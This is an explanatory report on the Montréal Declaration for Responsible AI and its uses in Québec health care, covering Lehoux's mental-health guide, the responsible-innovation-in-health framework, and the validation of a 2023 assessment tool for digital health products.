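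Déclaration de Montréal (2024), a French report on responsibility published on the Declaration's website, acknowledges that the legal boundaries of the notions it discusses still need defining before anyone can apply them effectively in governing AI. It also suggests drawing on the philosophers Hannah Arendt, Hans Jonas and Günther Anders. The legal side of responsibility was therefore still unsettled more than five years after the launch. The drafters had noted in 2018 that others could interpret the principles in legal terms, and for a patient harmed by a reliable system, that legal work matters more than clause 9.5 itself.

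### Whether the text has changed since 2018

The drafters called the Declaration an open document, to be revised as knowledge, techniques and users' experience developed. Dilhac and Abrassart thought it unreasonable to present it as final, because major AI innovations were arriving every two to five years. At that pace, a first revision would have been due by 2023. They also wanted a permanent institution to carry on the work.

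In June 2026, however, the Montréal Declaration website still presented the same ten principles and listed no revised version. Their English wording differed only in the autonomy principle, which had a few small changes, such as "environment" for "surroundings". The page omits the principles' clauses, so those could also have changed slightly.

The Montréal Declaration's *Toolkit* includes a guide to responsible innovation and AI in the healthcare sector, a grid for thinking through the ethical issues of an AI system, and a guide for deliberation. These tools can help a hospital apply the Declaration's clauses, but raising the 51% threshold or adding a rule for patients who can no longer consent would require revising the Declaration itself.

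## Lehoux's later work on AI in health and its use of the Declaration

Lehoux's clearest use of the Declaration after 2018 is in a guide to AI in mental health, which she and four colleagues wrote for OBVIA in November 2020. Her team's other work on AI in health relies mainly on RIH, and the article presenting the team's 2023 assessment tool doesn't mention the Declaration.

### The Declaration in a mental-health guide

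Mörch, Lehoux and colleagues (2020) wrote *Recommandations pratiques pour une utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle en santé mentale* for developers, entrepreneurs and researchers who hoped to use AI against the psychological effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. They noted that more than 80 institutions had published statements of AI principles, and said they chose the Declaration because it was exhaustive. They combined it with RIH and a checklist for AI in mental health and suicide prevention that Mörch and others had published the same year.

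The guide contains four fictional cases. In the first, a government pays health researchers and technology companies to analyse data from several social networks so it can monitor the population's mental health and adjust services quickly. Citizens' groups and public authorities object that the project threatens privacy and that nobody checked beforehand whether the public would accept it.

Mörch and colleagues link this case to the Declaration's principles of autonomy, privacy and democratic participation, and quote each one. They use RIH to ask whether the project meets a well-defined health need, whether something else could meet that need, and how the project would fit in with existing services. Their practical advice, which draws on the checklist, includes putting social network users on the steering committee and publishing a list of the risks. They add that, under Québec law, people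 can reasonably expect some privacy on Facebook even if their profile is public.

The authors therefore did more than cite the Declaration in passing, but they used it mainly to name the ethical problems and relied on other sources for how to address them. It is also unclear who proposed using it. Dilhac and Régis, both credited with the Declaration's final text alongside Lehoux, co-wrote the guide, and Mörch worked at the same laboratory as Dilhac.

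Five months earlier, Lehoux and Mörch had worked on a policy brief without Dilhac or Régis. In it, Lehoux and colleagues argued from four principles of responsible innovation taken from the researcher Jack Stilgoe and his co-authors: anticipating consequences, reflecting on one's own values and biases, including the people affected, and adapting quickly. They pointed out, for example, that a contact-tracing app needs to account for whether a plexiglass screen separated two people, and that it is only worth using if the government can offer enough tests. Dilhac or Régis may have brought the Declaration into the later guide, but two documents are too few to tell.

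That same June, *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Alami, Rivard and colleagues, 2020), which Lehoux co-wrote, applied RIH to AI in low- and middle-income countries. By 2023 the team had its own tool for assessing digital health products. *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* (Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) cites 66 references, none of which is the Declaration.

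Lehoux and her co-authors can't have overlooked the Declaration, since she and Mörch had both used it in the guide and the article thanks Régis for her comments. A likelier explanation is that their definition of responsibility comes from research on RIH and, as they write, "largely differs" from those used under the label of responsible AI. They seem to have left the Declaration out because they were drawing on a different field, so its absence isn't evidence that they had turned against it.

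### RIH and the ten principles

*To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles* (2024) defines responsible innovation in health (RIH) as a joint effort to meet ethical, economic, social and environmental requirements throughout the life of a health innovation, from its design and financing to its disposal. Assessors judge how responsible an innovation is by nine attributes in five value domains. The mental-health guide includes questions for developers about each attribute. The table below lists shortened versions of those questions with the closest match in the Declaration.

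| Value domain | Attribute | Question | Closest match in the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population health | Health relevance | How much illness and death does the problem cause? | Well-being, in general terms |
| Population health | Health inequalities | Who can benefit, and will gaps in access narrow? | Equity |
| Population health | Ethical, legal and social issues | What harm could follow, and how can developers reduce it? | Several principles, including privacy and autonomy |
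| Health system | Inclusiveness | Did the people affected take part in development? | Democratic participation, diversity inclusion |
| Health system | Responsiveness | Which problem of the health system does it solve? | None |
| Health system | Level and intensity of care | What resources does it need to work safely? | None |
| Economic | Frugality | Can more people benefit while using fewer resources? | Partial, under equity and sustainable development |
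| Organisational | Business model | Does the organisation create value for society too? | Partial, under equity |
| Environmental | Eco-responsibility | Did developers consider its environmental impact? | Sustainable development |

In Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH), a frugal innovation is affordable, easy to use and suited to the place where people will use it, so the cheapest product isn't necessarily frugal. The Declaration covers parts of this, since it favours energy-efficient equipment and wide access to digital tools. But an energy-efficient scanner could still cost more than a rural clinic can afford.

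The Declaration's equity principle calls for AI to bring social and economic benefits to everyone, and it supports shared algorithms and open data. This partly concerns who profits from AI, but no clause sets out what business model a company should use. RIH favours organisations that create value for society, not only for their shareholders.

The Declaration and RIH differ most on what health systems need. The Declaration says that AI should help people improve their health, and an app that helps healthy people sleep slightly better would do that. Under RIH, assessors would also ask how serious the problem was and whether the health system needed help with it. The difference makes sense, because the Declaration covers AI in every sector and RIH covers only health.

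Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their original RIH assessment tool didn't cover issues specific to digital products, such as data management, whereas the Declaration has a principle on privacy.

The framework for responsible innovation in health and the Declaration share a concern for equity, participation and the environment, but the dates don't show whether this reflects Lehoux's influence. *Introducing responsible innovation in health* (Silva, Lehoux and colleagues, 2018) presented the framework on 10 September 2018, ten months after the preliminary version of the Declaration and three months before the final one. The Declaration's organisers had already listed sustainable development as a possible new principle in June. Ideas could have passed in either direction through Lehoux, who worked on both, or both groups could have drawn on concerns that were common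 at the time.

### Why the team thought principles were not enough

The team based its case for a new tool on a review of existing ones. In *Tools to foster responsibility in digital solutions*, Lehoux, Rivard and colleagues (2023) searched nine databases for practical tools in English or French, dating from 2015 to 2021. They counted frameworks and sets of principles as tools if these came with clear operational explanations. They found 56 tools, 19 specific to health and 37 generic.

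The 56 tools contained 40 different principles, but 21 of these were missing from at least half of the tools. Only ten principles appeared in at least half of the health tools, compared with 19 for the generic tools. Transparency was the most common principle, at 83.8%, and environmental sustainability the least common, at 0%. These figures must be for subgroups, because a principle found in none of the 56 tools couldn't have been among the 40. The 83.8% matches 31 of the 37 generic tools, and the 0% is probably for the health tools.

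The team also complained that the developers of 82% of the tools didn't explain how they had made them. The rest had used workshops, consultations or similar methods, but none reported how they had assessed the quality of their tools. Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues argue that clinicians are unlikely to adopt a tool that doesn't seem credible. They also warn that such a variety of tools makes it easy to mix and match principles, so a company could presumably pick the ones it already meets.

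These criticisms are reasonable, but the counts are limited evidence for them. A tool for detecting bias in an algorithm may not need to cover energy use, and developers can follow a sound method without describing it. The Declaration falls within the review's dates and languages, though it may not have been operational enough to be one of the 56. Either way, the criticism about method hardly applies to it, because its organisers published long accounts of their workshops. A stronger objection to the Declaration is that its clauses give a hospital no way to measure how well a product complies.

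Régis, one of the Declaration's drafters, saw a similar problem. Consortium Santé Numérique's *Appel à l’action pour une innovation responsable en santé numérique* (2021), a call to action from a digital health group at the Université de Montréal, quotes her as saying that AI developers can't work out how ethical charters and the law apply to their situation. She thought closing this gap was important to keep developers interested.

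### How the assessment tool works

The 2023 tool is for digital health solutions that operate with or without AI, which the team calls DAI solutions. It has four premises, five screening criteria and 14 attributes. The premises, which define what the team means by responsibility, are that it depends on the context of use, that it means aiming for collective benefits, that digital products affect the determinants of health, and that these products should tangibly improve on what people already do.

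A product must pass screening before it can receive a valid score. One criterion requires public evidence, such as journal articles or regulators' reports, that the product is effective and safe. Another concerns whether the organisation behind the product refrains from selling users' data, explains its privacy and security measures and, for AI, says how it reduced bias in the training data. The product must also be generally available.

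Raters then grade the attributes from A, a high degree of responsibility, to D, "no particular signs of responsibility". A product with several Ds isn't necessarily irresponsible, because the grades don't measure harm. The team kept the nine RIH attributes and added five: human agency, care-centric interoperability, data governance, software frugality, and the eco-responsibility of programming and software. The grade for human agency, for instance, depends on whether patients and clinicians can understand the product's output, discuss it with staff, override it and appeal it.

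The maker of Vigilo, the companion robot from the 2018 workshops, would first need evidence that it was safe and effective. The assessment would stop if the company sold Soline's data. Otherwise, the raters would go on to matters that the Declaration barely covers, such as whether the robot was affordable and worked with the health service's other systems. They would include the robot's body in the assessment, since Vigilo's service depends on it. (For a heart-monitoring app, they would include a finger sensor made for the app but not the smartphone that runs it.) A good grade wouldn't settle whether Soline's family should be able to check every interaction.

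For a formal score, two to five people with research skills must gather the evidence, grade the product separately and then agree on each grade without averaging. Developers and hospital buyers can also use the tool informally to help them design or choose a product.

### What the tests showed

The team tested the new parts of the tool in two ways. The first was a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey separately, see the group's responses and then answer again. The researchers sent 799 invitations. Twenty-six experts completed the first round and 14 the second.

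To count as a consensus, at least 51% of the experts had to give an item one of the top two ratings out of five, and their answers had to be close together. In the first round, 69% rated the premise about collective benefits as important, but the answers were too spread out to meet the second condition. After two rounds, the experts had reached consensus on 22 of 26 items.

The most important of the four exceptions concerns the criterion about disclosing risks, because failing it can end an assessment. The experts didn't agree on whether it was applicable. The team revised the tool in response to their comments but didn't hold a third round, so the panel never voted on the final wording. The panel was also narrow for a tool meant to help clinicians. Of the 26 first-round experts, 21 worked mainly in higher education, only one worked mainly in a health care facility, and none were from Africa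 or Latin America.

The second test checked whether two people would grade the same product the same way. Rivard and Robson Rocha de Oliveira independently rated 25 real products, 13 of which used AI, including a screening system for diabetic eye disease. Their agreement on the five new attributes ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The lowest agreement overall, 0.79, was on the part of the risk-disclosure criterion that applies only to AI. They agreed only moderately on human agency at first, so the team rewrote its definition and the two raters graded it again.

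These scores are high, but they are weighted so that an A against a B counts as a much smaller disagreement than an A against a D. Both raters had also helped develop the tool, and they worked from the same prepared extracts. When start-ups had published too little about their products, Lehoux filled the gaps with material adapted from other developers' websites. This was a sensible way to test whether the scales were clear, but it left out the hardest part of a real assessment, which is finding the evidence and deciding what to do when there isn't any.

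The authors acknowledge that they didn't choose the raters or products at random, and that raters need to know the tool well. They also warn that new products have rarely been studied independently, that a company may change owners soon after an assessment, and that users will need to keep up with generative AI such as ChatGPT. A test in which raters from outside the team assessed products they had researched themselves would be much more informative. It is unclear whether anyone has run one, or whether hospitals were using the tool in 2025 and 2026.

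The article lists what each author did, which the Declaration's credits do not. Lehoux helped to conceive the study and analyse the results, supervised the work, obtained funding and wrote part of the first draft. Her contribution to the tool is therefore much easier to establish than her contribution to any clause of the Declaration.

Rivard, Lehoux and colleagues (2023) continued the team's environmental work by using RIH to study 34 tools. They asked what help innovators could get in making digital health products environmentally sustainable, and how their organisations' leaders were supposed to support them.

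### The Declaration in Québec health policy

Others working on health policy in Québec have given the Declaration more prominence. After a symposium in January 2020, Consortium Santé Numérique issued a call to action to speed up the digital transformation of health care. It proposed five priorities: modernising equipment, training staff, sharing health data, helping the health system to learn and innovate, and starting from what citizens and clinicians already do.

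The paper mentions the Declaration twice. It first describes the Declaration as a set of ethical principles for steering innovation towards desirable ends. Then, under data sharing, it calls for an ethical governance framework like the one the Declaration proposes, so that the public will accept research and applications that use personal data. Neither passage applies a particular principle or clause.

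Lehoux was a speaker or panellist at the symposium and one of 31 experts the consortium consulted. Four other people wrote the document. The experts also included Régis and Voarino, who had worked on the Declaration too, so there is no particular reason to credit Lehoux with the document's two references to it.

The healthcare guide in the Montréal Declaration toolkit came from the CHUM, Montréal's university hospital, in March 2022. The Declaration's website also lists a prototype code of ethics for health professionals among the tools that draw on the Declaration or take inspiration from it. Participants at the 2018 health tables had proposed codes of this kind. But the list is broad enough to include the Canadian government's tool for evaluating algorithms, so being listed doesn't show how much a tool draws on the Declaration.

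In 2024, Québec's health ministry gave the Declaration its most official endorsement in health. *Premières réflexions en intelligence artificielle responsable pour les non-spécialistes en intelligence artificielle* (Rogers and Oliveira, 2024) is written for administrative staff, professionals and managers in the health system. Its preface says that Québec has been a leader in defining responsible AI since the Declaration, and praises the democratic process behind it. Rogers and Oliveira argue that people from many occupations helped create the Declaration and should now help put it into practice.

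Rogers and Oliveira, however, draw on a 2022 framework for teaching AI ethics, by Bruneault and colleagues, for their account of the risks. They warn that a system that predicts crowding in Australian emergency departments might fail in Québec because of the climate. They also describe a service that automates 80% of its cases but then spends 80% of its time on the rest and gains no capacity.

That second warning resembles the premise in the 2023 tool that digital products should tangibly improve on existing practice. But the ministry doesn't list Lehoux as an author, collaborator or reviewer of the document, and the point is common enough that two groups could have reached it separately. The ministry used the Declaration mainly as a reason to involve staff in decisions about AI, whereas the mental-health guide that Lehoux co-wrote applied the Declaration's principles to specific cases.
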